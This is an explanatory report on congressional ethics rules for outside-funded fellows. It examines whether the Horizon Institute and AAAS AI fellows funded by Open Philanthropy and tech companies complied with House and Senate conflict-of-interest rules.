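# Congressional ethics rules and the privately funded AI fellows on Capitol Hill

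## When may a congressional office use staff paid by a private organisation?

A congressional fellow works temporarily for a US senator, representative or committee while being paid by an outside organisation. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows in key Senate offices through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December, Politico reported that AI companies were helping to pay for other fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). A watchdog group called the Horizon arrangement a conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy rejected the charge. The ethics rules at issue date largely from the 1970s and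 1980s, and their worked examples concern people like a drug-company scientist and the head of a corporation's legislative office.

Congress normally pays its staff with public money. Each member has a personal office, which handles constituents and the member's legislative work, and each committee has staff who prepare hearings and bills in its field. House members hire from an official allowance, and the House's Chief Administrative Officer pays the salaries. The Secretary of the Senate pays Senate staff. A fellow joins one of these teams for a limited time, often a year, and does much of what a policy aide does. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy's web page described the work as including "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". The office pays nothing for the fellow, who often has technical training that its permanent staff lack.

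The sponsor is the organisation that runs the programme and pays the fellow. The sponsor may get its own money from a funder, such as a foundation, a company or a rich individual. Some rules cover only sponsors, and some cover both.

### The ban on private support

Both chambers start from a ban on private funding of official business. The House adopted its Rule 24 on 2 March 1977, on the advice of a Commission on Administrative Review. The commission had concluded that no corporation, businessman or anyone else in private life could properly pay for the House's official business, and it wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. The House Ethics Committee described this history in a June 1990 letter to all members and still reprints an updated version of the letter.

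Rule 24 forbids "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements what the House gives a member to run an office. About ten weeks after the ban, the House Select Committee on Ethics applied it to donated labour as well, in its Advisory Opinion No. 6 of 9 May 1977. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), the select committee saw "no logical distinction" between a private gift of services and a private gift of money. On the face of it, then, work done for an office by someone on an outside payroll is a prohibited contribution.

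Senate Rule 38 has the same effect. The Senate Ethics Committee's page *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* lists three main sources allowed for official expenses: appropriated funds, the senator's own money, and the senator's excess campaign funds. Campaign funds cannot be used for salaries, which leaves the first two sources for staff. The committee summarises this as "Senate work = Senate pays" in its slides for new staff, the *U.S. Senate Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026).

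Outside organisations may give senators free research, memoranda and even legislative language, so long as the Senate office does not direct or control the organisation's work. A think tank can therefore give an office a draft bill but can't lend it an analyst who takes instructions from the senator's chief of staff. Fellows work in much this way, so fellowships need an exception.

### The educational exception

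The select committee made an exception for educational programmes in the same 1977 opinion. A House office may accept people from intern, fellowship or similar educational programmes if the programme primarily benefits the individual's education, rather than the member or office, and gives no undue advantage to special interest groups. (The committee made a separate exception for services from federal, state and local government agencies.) Under the Senate committee's similar test, the programme must primarily serve the fellow's education and not be "a means of performing core functions of Senate employees".

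The ban exists because private money that mainly buys labour for an office subsidises official business, which the 1977 commission objected to. The exception is for money that mainly pays for somebody's education, which does not subsidise official business even if the office gets some useful work along the way.

Fellows learn by doing the work, so their education is hard to separate from the benefit to the office. A scientist who spends a year helping to write a bill learns how Congress writes bills, but the office also gets help with its legislation. Whether the arrangement is allowed depends on the word "primarily", and neither the House manual nor the Senate page gives a test for it, such as a minimum number of teaching hours or a list of prohibited tasks. The House committee also says that unpaid volunteers must not supplant the regular duties of paid employees, but it does not repeat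 that condition in its guidelines for fellows.

Bordelon gave a different legal basis, writing that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit such as Horizon to pay fellows who serve in Congress or elsewhere in the federal government. This is plausible for executive agencies, because the Act allows an employee of an "other organization" to be assigned to a "Federal agency", and some nonprofits that advise or educate governments count as such organisations.

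The text gives much less support for Congress. Section 3371 defines "Federal agency" as an executive agency, a military department, a court or one of several named bodies. Those in the legislative branch are the Library of Congress, the Botanic Garden, the Government Publishing Office, the Congressional Budget Office, the Office of the Architect of the Capitol and the long-defunct Office of Technology Assessment. The definition doesn't name either chamber, any committee or any member's office. A senator's office could qualify only under the final clause, which covers "such other similar agencies" of the legislative and judicial branches as the Office of Personnel Management, the executive branch's personnel office, finds appropriate. That reading seems strained, because every legislative body on the list is a support institution, not an elected official's own staff.

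So a Horizon fellow at the Department of Defense probably serves under different law from one in a Senate office. Congressional placements rely on the educational exception and must meet its conditions.

### The House conditions

The House manual defines a fellow narrowly, as someone who serves temporarily "as part of an established mid-career education program" while still drawing their usual pay from the employer that sponsors them. This describes, for example, an engineer or a manager who will return to their job afterwards. It does not obviously cover someone who has just finished a doctorate or quit a job, and who lives on a stipend from a nonprofit set up to run fellowships.

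That person fits the definition of an intern much better. An intern is anyone who serves temporarily in a way "incidental to the pursuit of the individual's educational objectives", with or without pay from a sponsoring body, and the definition is not limited to students. The label seems to matter little in practice, because the committee sets nearly the same conditions for interns and fellows and does not hold strictly to its own wording. In one of the manual's examples, it accepts a "visiting fellow" from abroad whose only support is a stipend and health insurance from the programme that placed her.

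An entity not affiliated with a congressional office should run the programme and be willing to state in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members and their staff may choose among the candidates, but may not raise or hand out money for a programme that places people in their own offices.

The others concern what the fellow does. Private organisations may sponsor fellows provided the arrangement does not give "undue advantage to special interests". The committee does not define that phrase, but it draws from it a working rule that an office should not give a fellow duties that bring any "direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, or to anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, beyond broadening the fellow's own knowledge. This is broader than the 1990 letter, which mentioned only the sponsor, but the present text still does not mention funders. The manual leaves open whether a foundation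 that finances the sponsor counts as someone with whom the fellow is "affiliated".

Read literally, "direct or indirect benefit" is very broad, but the manual's Example 9 suggests a narrower reading. In the example, a scientist works for a pharmaceutical company that sponsors a mid-career fellowship programme. She offers to work for the House Science Committee for a year while the company keeps paying her salary. According to the manual, the committee may accept her, so long as she does not work on any legislation that "will directly benefit" the company.

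Example 9 is narrower than the general rule it illustrates because it covers only legislation, and only direct benefits. If the Science Committee takes up a bill to extend the patent on one of her company's drugs, she must stay away from it under both the rule and the example. If the bill instead raises federal spending on university research that every drug company draws on, her employer gains indirectly, so only the general rule would keep her off the bill. Hearings and oversight letters can also help a company a good deal, but they aren't legislation, so again only the general rule would keep her from working on them.

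The two are consistent if Example 9 is read as an easy case that was not meant to define the limit of what is allowed. But it is the manual's only example of a company employee who is still paid by the company, so an office that relied on it would have a reasonable defence.

### The Senate conditions

The Senate Ethics Committee defines fellows more broadly. In its 2021 guide for office administrators, it includes both private-sector employees and people on a fellowship from an outside entity, and gives a foundation as its example. Someone who receives a stipend from a nonprofit is therefore plainly a fellow in the Senate.

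The Senate Ethics Committee's web page is less clear about what that fellow may work on, because it words the rule in two different ways. Chapter 4 of the committee's *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003), which the page still lists as a resource, adds a passage on fellowships run by an "umbrella entity".

| Text | Whose money counts | What the fellow must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Web page, main text | A single company, individual or industry that "primarily" funds the fellow | Issues related to that funder's interest |
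| Web page, answer to a common question | Any outside entity that funds the programme | Issues related to that entity's interests |
| 2003 manual, umbrella programmes | Every source of the fellow's pay or expenses | Conflicts with the interests of any of those sources, judged case by case |

Under the main text, a fellow whose pay came in equal parts from a bank, an airline and a drug company would face no specific bar, because no single company or industry provides most of it. Three drug companies would be different, because together they are one industry. The wording in the answer has no such threshold, but it has its own ambiguity, because the "outside entity" could be the sponsor alone or also include the funder behind it.

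The narrower wording is older. It appears in the 2003 manual and is the only wording in a 2013 version of the Senate Ethics Committee's web page *Prohibition on Unofficial Office Accounts*, so the committee added the broader wording after that. But the committee already took a broader view in 2003. After the "primarily funded" sentence, its manual gives the example of a university professor whose fellowship money comes "in whole or in part" from a foundation, a government grant or another contractor. The funder's interests determine which matters she must stay out of, and may prevent her from working for some committees at all.

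Unlike the House manual, the umbrella passage addresses fellowships whose sponsor and funder are different organisations. When a foundation or similar body administers a fellowship, the committee "will look to each source of funds" that pays the fellow or the fellow's expenses. It does not consider an umbrella entity that contributes no money. The committee says that not every entity has identifiable legislative interests "but most do", and it advises offices to ask before a fellow starts.

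These texts favour the stricter reading, under which a Senate office should find out who is behind the sponsor and keep the fellow off those parties' issues. But the umbrella passage only tells offices to identify each source and consider it under Rule 37, the Senate's conflict-of-interest rule. It does not make every funder's interest an automatic bar.

The manual also relies on Interpretative Ruling 385, from July 1984. A senator wanted advice one day a week from a former Senate employee who by then headed a corporation's legislative office and would stay on the corporation's payroll. The committee allowed this but required the adviser to recuse himself from anything that might affect the interests of the corporation "specifically and its industry generally", and it expected the senator to monitor the adviser's work. Extending the recusal to a whole industry goes well beyond the House's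 Example 9. A later note to the ruling withdraws part of the permission. Under Interpretative Ruling 444, which the Senate Ethics Committee issued in February 2002, the senator would first have to determine that the arrangement mainly served the volunteer's education, which would be hard to argue for a Senate veteran who came to advise on hiring and office management.

### What the public can see

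The Senate requires two public filings on fellows, both under its Rule 41 (*Political Fund Activity; Definitions*). Form 41.6, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services*, covers anyone who works at least eight hours a week in more than four weeks of a calendar year and is paid by a source other than the US government. The supervising senator files the report. For committee staff, that is the chair, or the ranking minority member for minority staff. The report lists the fellow's office, approximate weekly hours, rate of pay and source of pay. The first report is due within a week of the fellow passing the four-week mark, further reports at the end of each quarter, and a last one within a week of the fellow's departure.

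The Senate manual requires offices to identify every source of a fellow's money to check for conflicts of interest, but the source-of-pay box on the public form calls for only the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization". A supervisor who fills it in as written may therefore never mention a funder.

Form 41.4, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct*, is for outside-paid fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days in a calendar year. The fellow agrees in writing to follow the Code as a Senate employee would, and the Senate then treats the outside pay as if it were a Senate salary of the same size. "Full-time" has its common-sense meaning, so someone who leaves half an hour before everyone else each day still counts. This form is also public.

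Well-paid fellows must also disclose their own finances. The rule covers anyone who works in the Senate for more than 60 days at a rate of at least 120% of the pay for GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. The threshold was $150,160 in 2025 and $151,661 in 2026.

The House has had no equivalent of Form 41.6. Under its 2022 manual, the sponsor should be willing to put its sponsorship in writing, but the office does not have to publish the letter or report the fellow's pay. Anyone who wants to know which House offices have fellows, and who pays them, has to rely on the sponsors' announcements or ask the offices.

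### Who answers for a breach

Under the House manual, a paid fellow must comply with the House Code of Official Conduct, the gift rule and the other standards that bind employees. But the House Ethics Committee concedes in the same manual that House rules "technically" cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees, and it does not consider a fellow on an outside payroll to be one. It therefore recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave in a way that reflects creditably on the House. If a fellow misuses the position, it is the member who has to answer to the committee.

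In the 104th Congress (1995–96) the committee found that Newt Gingrich, the Georgia Republican who became Speaker of the House in 1995, had inappropriately used a volunteer's services while assembling his leadership staff, and that the volunteer's routine presence in his office violated the ban on unofficial office accounts. In a second matter it found that another volunteer, an "informal advisor", fell outside the guidelines because he was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. It directed Gingrich to prevent any repetition. In the next Congress an investigative subcommittee looked at an outside organisation's paid employee who had been advising Gingrich on urban issues and sitting in on official meetings. It warned members not to let outside resources replace or supplement the work of official staff, but it brought no charge because the activity had stopped before the committee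 sent two earlier letters of reproval.

None of the enforcement cases in the manual involved a fellow from an established programme. They show how the committee treats outside help that has no educational programme behind it, but not how it would treat a real programme whose fellow worked on the sponsor's issues.

The Senate regulates individual fellows more strictly. A fellow who has signed Form 41.4 counts as a Senate employee under the Code, and the basic conflict-of-interest provisions of Rule 37 apply to every fellow, even one who stays a single day. The supervising senator still makes the first judgement about whether the programme is mainly educational, and must watch for conflicts as the work goes on. In a passage on fellows from federal agencies in the 2003 manual, the committee wrote that it "will not normally interfere" with the senator's judgement unless there is an actual conflict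 of interest.

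## What did Politico report about AI fellows in 2023?

Under the rules of both chambers, much depends on who pays a fellow and what the fellow works on. In his two Politico articles, Brendan Bordelon reported fairly fully on who paid but far less on the work, partly because several offices declined to describe it. The critics he quoted were mostly inferring what the fellows might do.

### How the money reached Horizon's fellows

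In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon traced the fellows' pay through Horizon and Open Philanthropy to Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first class. The same figure appears in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot.

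Most of that sum paid for fellows outside Congress. Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the 2022 class: ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. One of the two worked for Senator Martin Heinrich and the other for a Senate Commerce subcommittee. If every fellow cost about the same, the congressional share was around $400,000.

Open Philanthropy first advertised the fellowship under its own name, with a deadline of September 2021. It told applicants that it would pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a partner organisation, so it may have been both funder and sponsor for part of the first class. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that Horizon's team worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves.

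Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux". Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what portion of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists a grant of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and one of $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Together they exactly equal the revenue Horizon reported for 2022. Grantable dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023, so Horizon probably booked the pledge a year before the foundation reported the payment. Horizon spent about $4.4 million in 2022 and 2023 combined, so the two grants could have covered all its spending in both years, with some $7.5 million left over.

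Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy's launch grants gave Horizon "some runway" but that it now had to raise money widely. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The Amado foundation's two grants totaled $25,000. But Horizon took in a further $4.35 million in 2023, so the Good Ventures and Action Fund grants made up about 73% of its revenue to the end of that year. Some of the rest may have come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for wealthy donors. Grantable lists that foundation as giving Horizon $6.5 million. Moskovitz and Tuna had supplied most of Horizon's money, though Horizon may well have run its own affairs in 2023.

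### The offices and the work

Politico's Brendan Bordelon counted more than a dozen fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and named six congressional hosts. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal had just joined Josh Hawley in proposing that companies be required to have a government licence to work on advanced AI.

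| Host | What it told Politico about its Horizon fellow |
|---|---|
| Sen. Heinrich (D-N.M.) | The AI fellow always works under senior aides and legislative staff, and the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Rounds (R-S.D.) | No reply |
| Sen. Young (R-Ind.) | The fellow works on biosecurity and has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Sen. Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | Would not say whether the AI fellow was helping with the licensing plan |
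| House Science Committee | The AI fellow works under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The AI fellow, by then a full-time employee, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chip manufacturing and research |

Bordelon wrote that Horizon fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". He based this on the list of duties on Open Philanthropy's website and on photographs from the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives. The photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich.

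Neither piece of evidence ties a fellow to a particular bill. The 2021 advertisement lists drafting legislation in a general description of congressional placements, and sitting in on a forum shows access but doesn't show that a fellow wrote legislation. Some of the fellows quite likely helped write AI bills, since that is ordinary work for a congressional fellow and none of the offices denied it. But Bordelon did not identify any provision that a Horizon fellow drafted, or any that a fellow changed to suit a funder.

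### Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies

The article's other main finding concerned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

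Some fellows had industry backgrounds. Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. Heinrich's fellow in the 2022 class had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Open Philanthropy's list.

Levine replied that the OpenAI grant supported safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

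Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing requirements that few companies could meet, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. She also feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy. Levine disputed that licensing would shield large companies, saying that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most and leave start-ups alone.

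The companies' positions only partly fit Raji's first argument. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy therefore had ties to companies on both sides, and its closer ties were to Anthropic. Raji's second worry is about which risks a rich donor can get Congress to think about, so it would apply equally if Moskovitz had never owned a share in an AI company.

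### Who chose the fellows

Levine told Politico that Open Philanthropy had no "active role" in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's team were consultants to Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices.

Bordelon contrasted this with an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship considered candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also promised "ideological diversity" and said no particular worldview was expected. By October 2023, the passage was gone from Horizon's page about the programme.

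The 2021 advertisement asked slightly more loosely for an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, or relevant experience or expertise. None of this contradicts Zwetsloot outright, because someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and think the danger exaggerated. But a programme that recruits people for their interest in a subject will probably attract many who think it important. Levine's statement is harder to test. In the advertisement, Open Philanthropy wrote that outside advisers would "help us review" applications and that it would have to agree to any renewal. If the consultants wrote and carried out all of this, Levine was right, but an applicant in 2021 could not have told the two organisations apart.

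Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, and then talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. He also said that Horizon would refuse money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000.

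### The AAAS rapid response cohort

The second article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Politico, 3 December 2023), covered a much older sponsor, the Washington science nonprofit AAAS. It had placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, and had more than 270 fellows there in 2023. The federal government, science foundations and nonprofits provided most of the programme's money, but different backers funded six new AI fellows in Senate offices.

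The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told AAAS's chief executive, Sudip Parikh, that AI legislation could not wait for the next regular class in September 2024. Parikh agreed, and AAAS launched the cohort within two months of conceiving it.

Mundie also helped raise the money. He wrote to friends, many of whom he said ran the companies involved, and added a "small amount" of his own money. He told Bordelon that he acted entirely on his own initiative. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Mundie had not acted for OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment.

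Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied roughly 35 percent of the cohort's funding, according to AAAS's spokespeople. Foundations, nonprofits and individual donors supplied the rest. Bordelon did not report the total or what each company gave, so the dollar value of the companies' share cannot be calculated. None of the five companies gave to AAAS's wider fellowship programme that year, and these were Google's and OpenAI's first grants of any kind to AAAS.

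One of the nonprofit donors was Horizon, which gave $150,000 from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a profile of Horizon's grantmaking, lists the same sum, along with $240,000 for TechCongress, another congressional fellowship. Much of the $150,000 probably came from Moskovitz and Tuna, given where Horizon had got most of its money by then. Some of the cohort's fellows therefore had two layers of organisations between them and a funder.

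The fellows went to the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee, so Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from both programmes. Bordelon wrote that AAAS placed them in October. But the law firm Akin listed all six hosts in a notice dated 5 September, *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), so the appointments, at least, were made earlier. Akin described the fellowships as year-long. Two of the six fellows had worked for big technology companies.

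Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief programme officer, said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or which office took them. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. If the companies had any influence, it came before selection, when a man with ties to two of them persuaded AAAS to create AI fellowships for Congress and helped find the money.

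The offices again said little about the work. Four of the five senators' offices did not answer Bordelon's questions. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would "always stand up to industry and special interests". A Wyden aide praised past AAAS fellows but said more money for staff would reduce the need for them.

Bordelon also described two technology fellows from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit, who worked in House offices. The foundation advertised each under the name of a single company rather than a consortium. The fellow with Representative Barbara Lee was "presented by" Google, and the one with Representative Bennie Thompson was "presented by" Facebook. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent, said they had no say in choosing or placing the fellows, and the foundation did not reply.

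### Coverage and responses since 2023

Other outlets mostly repeated the October findings at first. In Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". That overstates the secrecy of the first class, since Open Philanthropy had published every fellow's name, background and host on its website. The backers of later fellows, whose sponsor was Horizon, were harder to identify.

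The main response from a member of Congress was a letter about the executive branch, which Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the National Science Foundation on 1 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited Bordelon's October article and argued that President Biden's executive order on AI would "protect powerful and established AI companies". Raji had made a similar argument about licensing, but she wanted stricter rules on present harms, while Cruz wanted fewer rules.

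Cruz also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, and asked all four agencies for documents by 15 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. In the letters, he asked about outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers federal agencies. He did not ask about fellows in Congress, although his own committee had hosted a Horizon fellow and then hired them.

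By late 2025, attention had moved from licensing to export controls on advanced chips. On 6 November, the Washington Examiner published Robert Schmad's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, close to Open Philanthropy, in which many people worry about catastrophic AI risks. Schmad reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and in August had introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

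Banks's office did not answer when Schmad asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so again only the timing connects the two. Schmad had firmer evidence about a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, because Horizon mentioned work "supporting export controls" in its own profile of her. Horizon told him that it took no policy positions and that hosts alone decided what the fellows worked on. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

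This episode makes it harder to describe outside-funded fellows as simply serving the AI industry. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured chip export controls. But these controls limit what Nvidia can sell, and Nvidia had helped pay for the AAAS cohort.

Two facts in the October article have since changed. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

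### Horizon in 2026

Horizon has grown to more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to its call for the 2027 class, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Only a small share of the total worked in Congress. Schmad counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, apparently over the programme's whole life.

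Horizon has also raised its pay. Ordinary fellows in the 2027 class will get a base salary of $130,000, and fellows in a new senior grade, for people with about 12 or more years' experience, will get at least $190,000. Senior fellows may work in Congress, where their salary would be well above the Senate's threshold for personal financial disclosure. Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. It has started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship as well, which is separate from the AAAS cohort and places people only in the executive branch.

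Horizon's funders have become harder to identify since 2023, when a reporter could trace most of its money to Moskovitz and Tuna. Horizon took in $13.1 million in 2024, and Grantable lists about $11.2 million in grants for that year from three organisations that manage donor-advised funds: the National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy. Donors to these funds give money to the managing charity and recommend where it should go, but public filings name only the charity. The money could come from many new supporters, as Horizon's account of its fundraising suggests, or from a few people, possibly including earlier funders.

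Congress is still short of the expertise that both programmes were meant to supply. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026), published on the AI news site Transformer on 20 October 2026, reported that no House member appeared to employ anyone directly to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who sits on the House Ethics Committee, was recruiting what looked like the first such employee, for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran calls the post a fellowship, but Irwin described it as a position on his personal staff.

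## Did the AI fellowships break the rules?

Nobody has shown that an AI fellow broke an ethics rule, and the offices said too little about the fellows' work for outsiders to check. Judging from the fellows' likely work, those in the Senate who worked on AI regulation probably went against the broader of the two Senate wordings, though not necessarily the narrower one. A Horizon fellow in the House probably complied with the House rules, which do not mention funders.

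| Fellow and task | Narrower wording | Broader wording |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellow advising a senator on AI licensing | Not allowed if most of the money was Moskovitz's and his views on AI count as an interest | Not allowed if Open Philanthropy's views on AI count as an interest |
| Rapid response fellow working on AI rules for a senator | Probably allowed, since AI companies gave about 35% of the money | Not allowed |
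| Horizon fellow working on AI for the House Science Committee | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless Open Philanthropy counts as "affiliated" with the fellow |

The Senate Ethics Committee uses the narrower wording in the main text of its web page and the broader wording in its answer to a common question. The House's narrower wording is in Example 9, about the drug-company scientist, and its broader wording is the general rule against any "direct or indirect benefit".

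### A Horizon fellow advising a senator on AI licensing

The closest real example is Senator Blumenthal's office, which would not say whether its Horizon fellow was helping with his licensing plan.

The fellowship has to be mainly educational, and the supervising senator decides whether it is. Horizon trains its fellows before they start, so a senator could reasonably decide that it qualifies. But in its tax return for 2022, Horizon described the programme as both "an educational experience" for experts and a way for policymakers to get expertise. The second purpose mainly benefits the senator's office, and Horizon didn't say which purpose was more important.

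Horizon pays the fellow, so it counts as a source of funds. The 2003 manual's passage on umbrella entities also covers whoever funds that pay, which here means Open Philanthropy and ultimately Moskovitz and Tuna. This is enough to meet the broader wording.

The narrower wording applies only if a single company, individual or industry "primarily" funds the fellow. It makes more sense to treat the money as Moskovitz's, even though a literal reading leaves out foundations. Otherwise, any billionaire could avoid the rule by giving through a foundation. The manual's example of a professor on a fellowship also includes foundation money.

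Open Philanthropy's grant paid for the first class, so those fellows met the "primarily" test. For fellows who started in 2023, the answer depends on whether one counts their funding as coming from the cash Horizon already had or from that year's donations. Horizon spent $222,005 in 2022 and ended the year with $11.8 million in cash, nearly all of it apparently from Good Ventures. In 2023 it received $3.9 million in new donations and spent $4.2 million, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings.

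If Horizon paid its fellows from money it already had in the bank, Moskovitz and Tuna funded nearly everything. If it spent the new donations first, those covered all but about $280,000, and who funded the fellows depends on who the new donors were. Grantable lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but that doesn't help because it doesn't fit Horizon's reported donations for either year. The first method seems fairer, because the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon arranged placements of one or two years, which it could hardly have promised without a reserve. Zwetsloot could have settled the question by telling Politico what share of the budget came from Open Philanthropy.

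If a funder's policy views count as an interest, Open Philanthropy clearly had an interest in AI licensing. People at organisations it funded were promoting the idea in Congress. Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that in April 2023 a researcher at RAND, a think tank, circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring. RAND said the money did not affect its recommendations.

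The same test would also catch some fellows who did not work on AI. Senator Young's Horizon fellow worked mainly on biosecurity, which was another of the funder's interests, and $10 million of the RAND money was for biosecurity.

### A rapid response fellow in a Senate office

Mundie wanted the AAAS fellows to advise Congress on AI legislation, so presumably at least some of the six worked on it.

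The five AI companies that helped pay for the cohort belong to one industry, so the narrower wording would apply if they "primarily" funded the fellows. They provided about 35% of the funding, which is not "primarily" in the ordinary sense. On a stricter reading, however, the word could mean "more than anyone else", and the AI industry may have been the largest block of donors. Some of the other 65% came from people close to the industry, such as Mundie, and without a figure for each donor it is unclear how close the industry's share came to half.

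Under the broader wording, the percentage does not matter. A fellow may not work on issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funded the programme, and Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia all funded it. It is hard to think of a serious AI bill that would not affect at least one of them. The broader wording would therefore have barred the fellows from working on the legislation that Mundie wanted them to advise on.

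The Senate Ethics Committee probably holds the broader view today. It applies the restriction, in an answer on its *Conflicts of Interest* page, to any fellow who takes pay or expenses from "an outside entity", and leaves out the word "primarily". The page has figures for 2026, so the committee may have written this answer after the first AI fellows left. A senator who read only the main text of the other page in 2023 would have had a reasonable defence.

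Tim Stretton, who ran the congressional oversight initiative at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), thought the AAAS arrangement showed an improper level of industry influence. He told Bordelon that most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase funded staff who worked on the Banking Committee. He considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to help produce legislation that "directly or indirectly" benefits the companies or industry that fund them.

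AAAS and the companies replied that the companies had not chosen any of the fellows. This is a useful safeguard, because it stops a company from placing its own employee in an office. But it does not answer Stretton, because both Senate wordings depend on where the money comes from and what the fellow works on, not on who picked the fellow. Google, IBM and OpenAI also said they gave the money to help Congress understand and regulate AI, and in saying so they conceded that they expected the fellows to work on AI regulation.

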